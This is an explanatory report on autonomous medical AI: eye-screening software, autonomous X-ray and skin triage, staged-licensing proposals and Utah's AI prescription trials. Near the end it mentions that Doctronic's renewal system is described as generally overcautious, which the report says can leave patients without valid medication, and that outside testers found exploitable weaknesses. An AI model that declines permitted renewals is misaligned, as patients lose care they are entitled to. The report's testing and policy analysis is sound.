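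The missed cases also tend to be less urgent. The software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy. It did worse at detecting swelling at the centre of the retina, which threatens sight directly, and missed 3 of the 19 patients whose scans showed it. Patients it misses are tested again a year later, if they come back. But the software may miss disease in the same eye again for the same reason, and some people may stop seeing their eye doctor because of a negative result.

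This defence depends on how many patients would otherwise go without an exam. England has run a national eye screening programme since 2003, in which up to three trained people grade each patient's photographs. The programme reached 82.7% of those invited in 2017–18, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Where a programme like this exists, AI has to be compared with its graders, and a sensitivity of 87% might be lower than theirs.

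### Trials and everyday use since 2018

Two competitors have joined IDx-DR on the American market. EyeArt, made by Eyenuk, received FDA clearance in 2020. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81% in a pooled analysis of 17 studies and 162,695 exams. AEYE-DS, which needs only one picture of each eye, followed in 2022. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials of AEYE-DS with sensitivities of 92% to 93% and specificities of 89% to 94%. Most of these researchers work for the manufacturer, and the second trial re-examined patients from the first with a handheld camera, so the three results are not fully independent.

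Accuracy can drop when a system moves to new clinics. At a public health centre in India, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* found that a different AI system caught 78.9% of the cases that needed referral, but only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, swelling at the centre of the retina. Advocates of the narrow approach want evidence for each system and setting because an Indian clinic could not have learned this from an American trial of another product.

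*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which tested whether AI gets more patients examined. The trial randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 either to an AI exam during a diabetes appointment or to a referral to an eye doctor. All 81 in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group within six months. The AI group's 100% completion rate is largely due to the trial's design, because patients who had agreed to take part had the exam on the spot. The trial used the AI software, IDx-DR, on patients below its authorised minimum age of 22. The software flagged 25 patients, and a specialist's later review of the images implies that about 15 of them did not have diabetic retinopathy.

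Only 16 of those 25 patients saw an eye doctor. If the same 64% applied to the worked example, 111 of the 174 patients caught would reach a specialist. That is only slightly more than the 100 who would have seen a specialist anyway if half of all patients went every year. An AI exam therefore prevents much less blindness than you would expect from its accuracy, unless clinics also get patients to their next appointment.

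Giving patients the result immediately seems to make them more likely to follow up. In a Rwandan trial described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 51.5% of patients who received the AI result at once took up their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader.

The best evidence from everyday American use comes from Johns Hopkins. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* compared Johns Hopkins primary care sites in 2019 and 2021, covering more than 17,000 patients. The share of patients tested each year rose by 7.6 percentage points more at sites that had adopted AI than at the others. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the AI sites and fell by 0.6 points elsewhere. Leong and colleagues later found that AI screening was associated with more African-American patients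 reaching an eye specialist. Neither study assigned sites or patients at random, so other differences between the clinics could explain part of the gains.

AI can also save specialists' time. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, researchers randomly chose the days on which a clinic used AI for diabetic eye exams. On AI days, specialists completed 1.59 visits an hour with diabetic patients, 40% more than the 1.14 on other days.

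Very few Americans have had one of these exams, however. Eyes On Eyecare reports that clinics billed the code for automated retinal analysis 3,440 times in a sample of 154,136 instances of diabetic eye imaging. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues estimate that the two older systems do under 0.1% of all American screenings. They blame IDx-DR's desktop camera, exams that can last 30 minutes, and the need for eye drops in roughly one patient in four. They sell a rival product, but their figure for eye drops matches IDx-DR's own trial. Eight years after the first authorisation, a lack of legal permission is evidently not the main obstacle to using these systems.

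### Chest X-rays, skin lesions and back pain

Europe has approved systems that do other narrow tasks alone. The table compares three of them.

| System | What it decides alone | What it passes to a person | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink (Oxipit) | That an adult's chest X-ray is normal | Every other X-ray | Approved under EU rules; UK law still requires a human signatory |
| DERM (Skin Analytics) | That a skin lesion is benign | Lesions that may be cancerous | Recommended for NHS use in England in 2025 while hospitals gather more evidence |
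| Flok Health | Whether a patient's back pain suits its service, then diagnosis, treatment and discharge | Patients with more complex symptoms | Approved under EU rules in October 2025 |

ChestLink reports and signs off X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence, and radiologists read the rest. According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, ChestLink launched in 2022 and Sectra bought its maker, Oxipit, in April 2026. The maker has to set a very cautious threshold for clearing X-rays, because nobody will look again at the ones the software clears. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems tuned to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays recognise only 28% to 67% of the normal ones.

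This caution limits how much work the software saves. *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* (Morton, 2023) describes a Danish study of 1,529 patients in which ChestLink could have removed up to 28% of normal X-rays from radiologists' lists. *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* (AuntMinnie) describes a British evaluation of 82,761 X-rays, about 45% of which were normal. Together, these figures suggest that ChestLink would take over about 13% of all chest X-rays, slightly below the 15% to 40% that Oxipit advertises. Before a hospital switches ChestLink on, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's own past X-rays to estimate the local figure.

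DERM assesses magnified photographs of moles and other lesions that a family doctor has referred as possible skin cancer. Hospitals that let it work autonomously can discharge patients without a dermatologist's opinion if it classes their lesions as benign. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS in England on treatments and technology, recommended its use for three years on condition that hospitals collect more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown skin.

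Flok Health's app does the most. It asks about a patient's back pain, decides whether it can treat the patient safely and, if so, provides weekly video appointments with an AI physiotherapist until discharge. One of Flok's clinicians assesses patients with more complex symptoms. Digital Health's *AI physiotherapist approved to make autonomous decisions* (2025) reports that a 12-week pilot in Cambridgeshire more than halved waiting lists for back pain, but waiting lists don't measure diagnostic accuracy. Back pain occasionally comes from cancer, infection or a compressed spinal cord, and the most important measure of safety is how often the app accepts one of these patients by mistake.

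Apart from Flok's app, these systems make the final decision only when they find nothing wrong. If the eye software, ChestLink or DERM flags possible disease, a specialist examines the patient or the image. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the eye exam as screening for referral, not as a final diagnosis. That is fair for positive results, but no one rechecks a negative result for a year, so in practice it is an official diagnosis. For these systems, the share of negative results that are wrong is therefore a better guide to safety than overall accuracy.

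### Disease the software was not looking for

The main objection to narrow systems is that patients can have more than one disease. An eye doctor who checks a patient for diabetic retinopathy may also notice glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, or macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. IDx-DR reports only on diabetic eye disease, and a patient may take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

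In the pivotal trial, readers found a possible sign of glaucoma in 11 of the 819 patients, and the software did not refer 6 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of patients with such a sign have the disease, so the software would have sent home about 2 people with glaucoma. It also did not refer 13 patients with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. It referred the other patients with these signs for diabetic retinopathy.

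Abràmoff and colleagues reply that good evidence supports screening for diabetic retinopathy, but not for glaucoma or macular degeneration, and that the trial was too small to measure accuracy for either of those diseases. A patient who would otherwise have had no exam also loses nothing when the software does not report glaucoma. This reply is convincing for patients without an eye doctor. It is much weaker for someone who used to see an ophthalmologist every year and now has the AI exam instead, because the AI exam checks for less.

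Developers could extend the software to check for more diseases. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* tested AI for several retinal diseases and glaucoma at once on 1,652 images, and the AI caught about 90% of cases needing referral. However, the researchers had excluded 21% of the original images. Checking for more diseases also produces more false alarms. If software checked for five independent diseases with 95% specificity for each, about 23% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm.

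Someone must also decide whether a patient belongs to the group the software was tested on. The IDx-DR trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent loss of sight, because these symptoms call for a full examination whatever a photograph shows. Similarly, Nash and colleagues note that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if a chest X-ray is normal. In both cases the software can read the image correctly and the patient can still get the wrong care, so someone has to check symptoms before the software is used. The narrow approach moves this judgement to the nurse or receptionist who decides which patients get the test.

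### Whether a general model can fit

Many LLMs can interpret images as well as text. In *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025) tested whether general-purpose models could meet the standard for an autonomous eye exam. They gave retinal photographs from a public collection to four models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that a model rates a random patient with the disease as more suspicious than a random patient without it. Retina specialists scored about 0.94 on the same photographs. With its threshold set to catch most disease, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 63%. Among the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, it would miss 24 people with the disease, about as many as IDx-DR, but refer 296 healthy people,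 compared with 74 for IDx-DR.

Even this comparison favors GPT-4o, because the photographs were graded against a less demanding standard than in the IDx-DR trial and the models may have seen some of them in training. Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. Before the researchers adjusted its threshold, GPT-4o caught 54% of cases with a minimal prompt and 63% when the prompt included examples. Google's model failed to return a usable answer for 15% of patients with the minimal prompt.

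All four models date from 2024, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so these scores are little guide to what an LLM could do today. Testing a general model at all is a harder problem. IDx-DR's trial plan called for at least 149 patients with the disease. On the same plan, an LLM that diagnosed 500 conditions would need about 75,000 patients, and the country may not have enough patients with the rare diseases. Hunt and colleagues say that a rigorous study of even one task often costs tens of millions of dollars. IDx also kept its software unchanged throughout the trial, while LLM developers replace their models every few months.

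Hunt and colleagues suggest turning the general model into a narrow one. A developer would fix the prompt, the type of image, the permitted answers and the threshold for one task, then test the model with those settings. State medical boards could license it for that task, much as they license physician assistants, at first only to assist a clinician. The researchers point out that boards do not test human doctors this way. They say ophthalmologists catch only 30% to 40% of diabetic eye disease when measured against the strictest standard, and would fail the FDA's requirements for an autonomous device. But Hunt and colleagues also worry that a licence might require AI only to match the average clinician, while devices like IDx-DR have to do better.

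A package like this could work for a well-defined complaint, such as a simple bladder infection in a healthy young woman, but many patients arrive with vaguer ones. Someone who has been tired for a month could have anaemia, depression, an underactive thyroid or cancer, and no narrow system can help until somebody has worked out which of these to test for.

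## The view that AI should earn a licence in stages

Some doctors and policy researchers would license general AI systems in stages, much as medicine licenses doctors. A doctor can treat a patient who has been tired for a month without having been tested on every possible cause. Doctors pass exams that sample their knowledge, treat patients for several years while senior doctors check their work, and hold a licence that they have to renew. An AI system would pass an exam, treat patients under supervision and then receive permission to do certain things alone for a year or two. Regulators could widen that permission if the system did well, or withdraw it.

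Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues argued for licensing AI in stages in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025. In April 2026 Alon Bergman, also at Pennsylvania, published a scheme for doing so in JAMA with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel. Four months later Wachter was defending the work doctors do unnoticed, and Emanuel had co-written the JAMA essay that angered many of them. Evidently, people can agree on licensing AI in stages even if they disagree about how much it should eventually be allowed to do.

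Bergman explained the scheme in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, using the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the health centre as a trainee, with clinicians reviewing its cases, until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. Its licence would cover a defined scope in that setting. For instance, the system might take histories and recommend next steps but need a clinician to prescribe. It would hand over anything serious or outside its scope, and its licence would lapse after a year or two unless the regulator renewed it.

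This approach makes testing a general system affordable, because a licence would rest on a sample of exam questions and then on whichever patients came to the clinic, instead of on a separate trial for every condition. But many dangerous diseases are rare. If 1,000 people came during the supervised period, a disease that affects one visitor in 5,000 would have about an 80% chance of never appearing. Young doctors have the same gap in their experience, but they keep working near colleagues who may have seen the disease.

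An AI trainee also differs from a human one in ways that make supervision harder. A doctor who can recognise appendicitis in March can still do so in September, but an LLM's developer may have replaced the model by then, making the cases clinicians reviewed in March weaker evidence about the current model. Annual renewal would be too slow unless a new version also triggered a new check. A doctor who tends to miss appendicitis in pregnant women will harm a few patients in a career, while an AI system with the same weakness would repeat the mistake in every clinic that used it. However, its developer could correct the mistake everywhere at once, which no medical school can do for its graduates.

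### The argument from doctor shortages

Supporters of staged licensing mostly argue from the shortage of doctors. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI can either make existing clinicians faster or take over a defined part of their work with little or no supervision. Bergman thinks only the second can close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. If AI let each doctor see 25 patients a day instead of 20, a clinic with four doctors would gain 20 appointments a day, but a clinic with no doctor would gain none. Bergman adds that seeing more patients can worsen burnout among the remaining doctors.

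In Utah, for example, 24 of the 29 counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Rural areas typically have fewer than one provider per 1,000 residents, and some counties have none. The AI company Doctronic cited these figures, from a 2024 newspaper report, when it applied to renew prescriptions in the state. Its application is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, both sides signed in October 2025. Doctronic also cites estimates that Americans' failure to take their medicines as prescribed costs $100 billion to $300 billion a year in health care. Expired prescriptions can account for only part of that, since people also stop taking pills they have at home.

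Shortages of healthcare providers suggest that delay in licensing AI could harm patients. The Cicero Institute, a policy group that has written a model licensing law for states, calls provider shortages and waiting times "present harms, not hypothetical ones". A patient who waits three months for an appointment can be harmed by the wait, and a regulator who counts only an AI system's mistakes will overlook that harm.

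But while clinicians review every case, an AI system uses doctors' time as well as saving it, and most of the extra capacity comes only when they review less. A company or state that has promised shorter waits therefore has a reason to relax review early. The obvious safeguard is to set in advance the conditions for relaxing review, and have someone other than the company decide whether it has met them.

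Handing over serious cases also requires a person to receive them. If Bergman's rural health centre has no doctor, the AI system can send a patient with suspected cancer only to a video call or a distant hospital, and some patients will not go, as happened in the ACCESS trial of AI eye exams. A doctor shortage in one place is also little reason to use AI in places without a shortage. Someone in Salt Lake City with a good doctor could get worse care by switching to an AI system that would clearly improve care for someone in a county with no doctor.

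### Who would grant the licence, and for what

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department. Developers' fees would fund it, and its certificates would bind the states. States would keep control of matters such as supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage, but Bergman would discourage them from judging clinical competence themselves. Bressman would accept either a new office or one inside the FDA. In their interview with Penn LDI, Bergman and Bressman both objected to a patchwork of state rules, and Bressman warned states against letting developers set the terms.

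A federal certificate would not show that a system works in a particular hospital. Bergman therefore calls local testing "nonnegotiable" and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals learned from it that a seller's good results may not hold for their own patients. Bergman would have each hospital measure outcomes in its own population and plan for retiring a system as well as installing it.

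The AMA's non-binding framework of October 13, 2026 proposes a more limited kind of permission. According to Kallur's summary, health care providers should first ask what clinical function the AI performs and for which patients. They should then ask what evidence supports that use, what would happen if the AI failed, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the outcome. They should keep revisiting the evidence and the oversight as results come in.

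The AMA also uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines it as authorisation for a system to work "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". In *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), Azra Bihorac, a practising doctor, contrasts this with the Cicero Institute's act. A system might be authorised to diagnose bladder infections in healthy young women under the AMA's approach, whereas the Cicero act makes the company behind the system a health care provider with its own patients. Bihorac objects that the act's licence binds a company while software makes the decisions, whereas a doctor's licence binds a person whom others can examine, discipline and ask for an explanation.

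The two approaches are closer on scope than on legal status. The Cicero act also limits a licensed service to uses that match its validated performance, so a licence for acne would not cover chest pain. The two approaches differ more on who decides, what the AI has to show, and when a clinician may stop checking every case.

| Proposal or program | Who gives permission | What the AI must show | When per-case review can end |
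|---|---|---|---|
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | A new federal office | Exam scores at or above the human median, then adequate results with supervised patients | After the supervised period, for tasks within the licence |
| Cicero Institute | A state licensing director, with an advisory board | For a full licence, results at least as good as a reasonably prudent clinician's | Possibly on the first day, because the state may require review but need not |
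| AMA framework | Health care providers, function by function | Evidence that matches the consequences of failure | When evidence, performance and risk justify it |
| Utah's trials | The state's AI office and its licensing division together | Agreement with the doctors who review its cases | After a set number of cases, if the state approves |

Only Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel make a medical exam the entry requirement, and they treat a good score as permission to start supervised work. Unlike the other proposals, the Cicero act describes a trainee period that a fully autonomous system can go through without a clinician approving its cases.

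### The Cicero Institute's model act

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the Cicero Institute. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) appeared as version 2.0 on August 17, and version 2.1, which followed on September 25, keeps its main terms. It creates a new type of licensed company with the unwieldy name "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The licence carries one of four autonomy levels:

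- L0 is for systems that need no licence but want one, for example so that they can bill for their services.
- L1 is for advice on critical or urgent conditions, if people rely on it in place of their own judgement.
- L2 is for systems that diagnose or treat under a clinician who can intervene.
- L3 is for systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without human supervision of each case.

Whether a company needs a licence depends on how autonomous its software is and which illness it deals with. Software that suggests how to manage a long-term condition such as high blood pressure does not need one. Software that treats the condition needs an L2 licence if it is supervised and an L3 licence if it works alone. Systems at both levels may prescribe drugs other than controlled substances, the legal category that includes opioids and stimulants.

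Every new licence is provisional, normally for at least two years. During that time the state may limit the system to certain counties, illnesses or numbers of patients, or require doctors to confirm a set number of its decisions. To get a full licence, the company must show that its system performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. A company with clearly good results can apply to end the provisional period early.

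The act also gives state officials 30 days to say whether an application is complete and then 90 days to decide. They can extend the second deadline by 30 days for an ethics review. If they miss it, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once one of its own officials swears that it meets the requirements. This licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first. Cicero included the rule because an agency could otherwise block an application by ignoring it. But the August text does not limit automatic licences to low-risk or supervised systems, so a fully autonomous system could treat patients for three months before any state official had judged it safe. An overloaded agency could easily miss the deadline. Utah's AI office has asked the state's medical board for help with about 40 proposals, and deciding that many in 90 days would mean one decision roughly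 every two days.

General rules that restrict AI providers need a two-thirds majority on the advisory board, or six of its nine votes. The governor appoints four clinicians, four experts in fields such as technology, ethics or patient safety, and one member who represents the public. The four experts could therefore block a rule that all the clinicians supported. The state must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. It can still limit or suspend an individual company.

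Cicero wants to stop doctors from using safety rules to protect their incomes, a reasonable worry about any profession that regulates its competitors. Bihorac replies in Nonalgorithmic that the two-thirds rule, together with a cap on some damages and the act's insurance provisions, serves the economic interests of AI companies. Both can be true, because the two-thirds rule makes it harder to restrict AI whether the reasons are good or bad.

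An exception to the limits on location and patient numbers also weakens the comparison with a medical trainee. The limits do not apply to consenting patients who have a severe, life-threatening or terminal illness, or who cannot see a suitable clinician in time. Hospitals normally give new trainees simple cases first, but this exception lets some of the sickest patients use the service early. It also requires a doctor's referral or attestation, so patients who cannot see a suitable clinician in time still need a doctor to qualify.

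The other provision requires companies to keep a copy of each version of their system for two years, so that inspectors can rerun the logic behind a patient's treatment. But the Cicero Institute exempts components that the company cannot access, such as general-purpose LLMs. If a company built its service on another firm's LLM and that firm retired the model, inspectors might be unable to reproduce the diagnosis they were investigating.

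It is also uncertain how useful a state licence would be without FDA clearance. The act treats autonomous AI as a professional service, not a device, and offers one class of licence that does not depend on the FDA. But federal device law would still apply, and the act does not authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits.

No state has passed the act. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and both failed. The Iowa bill, HSB 766, used the same name for the new type of provider, and the state's independent physicians opposed it. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among conservative state legislators, has also posted the proposal as a draft called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if legislators on the council's board approve it. In Congress, at least one bill would license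 AI to prescribe drugs.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has begun testing staged permission without creating a licence. A 2024 law set up the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a regulatory sandbox that waives certain rules during supervised, time-limited trials. The office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the profession. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a trial may last 12 months at first, with up to two 12-month extensions. The state can end a trial at any time.

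Its first medical trial, Doctronic's, went live around the start of 2026. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. This is not diagnosis, because a clinician has decided what the patient has and which drug to give. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure runs out on a Friday evening. He opens an account, proves his identity and photographs the bottle. The system checks a national prescription database, and if a doctor has changed his dose since the bottle was filled, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks whether the drug is working, what else he takes, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or the blood tests his treatment requires. If his answers fit the guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. He can ask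 for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system. After a limited number of renewals, he must see a clinician. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a launch price of $4 a renewal and a list of 190 permitted drugs.

The signed agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase, and doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can move to the second. The change makes sense because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets would be poor evidence of how well the AI handles blood thinners. The original formulary has at least nine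 classes of drugs. If those are the groups, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can reach the second phase.

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, co-written by the company's founders. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%, presumably because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of cases. These results are good for new complaints such as a sore throat, but they are weak evidence about prescription renewals, where the system has to detect when someone should stop taking a drug they have taken for years.

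Utah's licensing division agreed not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if they rely on the AI and have no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that the professional standards for the named clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement.

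### The medical board's call to suspend the trial

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the trial immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the state had told them about the agreement only once the system was running. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

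The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that the AI had to make the same checks as a clinician, and that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch. It also reminded the board that its role is advisory and invited it to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

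The state's reply is convincing about the first phase, when the system could not renew prescriptions on its own, but less so about the later phases, which are the point of the trial. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the letter did not give the specialists' overall conclusions and the department did not immediately answer questions about them. Alan Smith, the board's chair, had told a meeting in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

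The board and Doctronic also describe renewals very differently. Doctronic says that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a system that asks about side effects every time could be more careful than current practice, even if it falls short of the board's ideal. But a doctor may have let a prescription run out on purpose. For example, a doctor who prescribes 90 days of a blood pressure drug may want to check the patient's kidneys before prescribing more, and a $4 renewal removes the patient's reason to come back. According to KUER, Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told the board that individual doctors could not opt out, because the choice belonged to the patient.

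The board did gain some influence afterwards. It formed a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. The state has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

### Results so far

The state published a short assessment after about three months of operation, when Doctronic had filed two monthly reports. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In its own analysis, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and the doctors as a "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers found potential weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, but the office judged that the safeguards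 made harm to ordinary users much less likely.

While doctors approve every renewal, an absence of serious incidents is expected and cannot show how the system would do alone. Disagreements between the doctors and the AI are more useful because they include mistakes that might have reached patients without the doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is about as much agreement as a reviewer could hope for, but the slides give no rate, and two doctors who agree can both be wrong.

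The slides also describe the system as generally overcautious, "which is good". Caution is the better fault in a new system, but if the system declines a valid renewal, the patient may go without tablets until a doctor is free, which is the problem the trial was meant to solve. At three months, the office had no solid evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories. It had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

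Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and the trial can continue only if the office makes a new decision to allow it. Two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, also have agreements for prescription renewals. The number of drugs permitted in each of the three trials ranges from about 20 to about 200.

### Acne diagnosis and first prescriptions

Utah has approved its first trial of an AI system that can start a treatment, run by Nolla Health. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported the approval on October 5 and a starting price of $4.99 a month. Unlike Doctronic's system, Nolla's makes a diagnosis. It assesses a patient's acne, decides how severe it is and chooses among eight topical drugs, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid.

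The system must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, who has severe or deep cystic acne, or who has another condition that makes the drugs unsafe. It may not prescribe tablets, which rules out isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause birth defects. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls these exclusions "hard stops". They should work well when the system has the right facts, but a woman who does not yet know she is pregnant will answer the pregnancy question wrongly. Restricting the system to skin treatments limits the harm when this happens.

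Nolla's review is stricter than Doctronic's at the start, when two doctors must independently approve each prescription.

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | One doctor, at first for 250 patients, now for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Two doctors, for the first 100 prescriptions |
| Review of every case afterwards | The next 1,000 patients | The next 400 prescriptions, checked weekly |
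| Sampled audit | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

To leave the first stage, Nolla's system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops, and the company must apply to move on. Over 100 prescriptions, the system could disagree with the doctors about five patients and still advance. That seems acceptable if the disagreements are over which of two similar creams to prescribe, but much less so if one of the five patients had a skin infection that the system took for acne. The agreement rate counts these disagreements equally, so the state also needs to look at what each one was about.

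During the first stage, the AI's assessment is only a suggestion, because no prescription reaches the pharmacy until two doctors agree. From the second stage, a patient could have the cream before any clinician had seen the case, and the AI's diagnosis of acne would be official. A doctor would review the case within a week and could still call the patient back. Patients can ask for a free video consultation with a doctor at any hour. If serious harm occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full review.

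Acne is a sensible place to start. The office's rule is to be less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo, and using the wrong cream for a few weeks rarely does lasting damage. For the same reason, success with acne would be poor evidence that an AI system could be trusted with chest pain. A system that diagnoses only acne would also do little for a county with no doctor, where people need many different complaints diagnosed.

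On the same day, Utah announced a second trial of this kind, in physical therapy for women after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The company, Expect Fitness, may assess patients, screen their symptoms and give them exercises. Outside evaluators will now vet new proposals alongside the clinicians who already do so.

Utah is also considering a path closer to a doctor's career. Under one long-term model in the state's slides, the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training and the state would monitor a "digital residency". The licensing division would then enforce standards as it does for physicians. The office presented this model as a hypothesis and asked the medical board to help evaluate it.

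## The view that human review should end where it makes care worse

In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who correct its work will mostly make it worse. Utah's trials and the other staged schemes all start by requiring a doctor's approval as a safeguard. If the essay is right, that requirement will eventually harm the patients it is supposed to protect.

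Emanuel used to call such ideas nonsense. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Vinod Khosla kept telling him at conferences in the 2010s that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, and Emanuel would reply that the work was too complex. He reconsidered after Robert Wachter sent him the manuscript of a book about AI in medicine. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Neal Khosla's company, Curai Health.

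### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI already matches or beats doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, drawing up a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. This is a finding, mostly from simulated cases.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill. This is a forecast.
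3. Where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor lowers the result. This is a finding about past experiments, but a forecast about newer models in ordinary clinics.
4. Required review will therefore come to harm patients, in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. This is a forecast that depends on the other three premises.

This view requires only that AI make fewer mistakes than both a doctor working alone and a doctor working with AI, not that it make none. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that AI will inevitably make mistakes, just as doctors do.

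The essay cites evidence for the first premise on each task. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) give the main figures.

| Task | AI's result | Doctors' result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 97% favourable ratings for drawing out complaints | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
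| Differential diagnosis | Correct diagnosis ranked first in 60% | 15.9%, on a subset of the cases | 377 complex cases |
| Choosing tests | Correct diagnosis about four times as often, at $2,396 a case | $2,963 a case, without colleagues, books or internet | 56 difficult cases |
| Prescribing treatment | Optimal recommendation in 77.1% | 67.1% | 461 real patients |
| Managing chronic disease | Best insulin dose in a median of 15 days | More than 56 days | A randomised trial in type 2 diabetes |

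The two studies of real patients in this table measure treatment, while the evidence on diagnosis comes from simulations and prepared cases. The insulin result may also be due as much to the software's availability as to its judgement, since it can adjust a dose between appointments.

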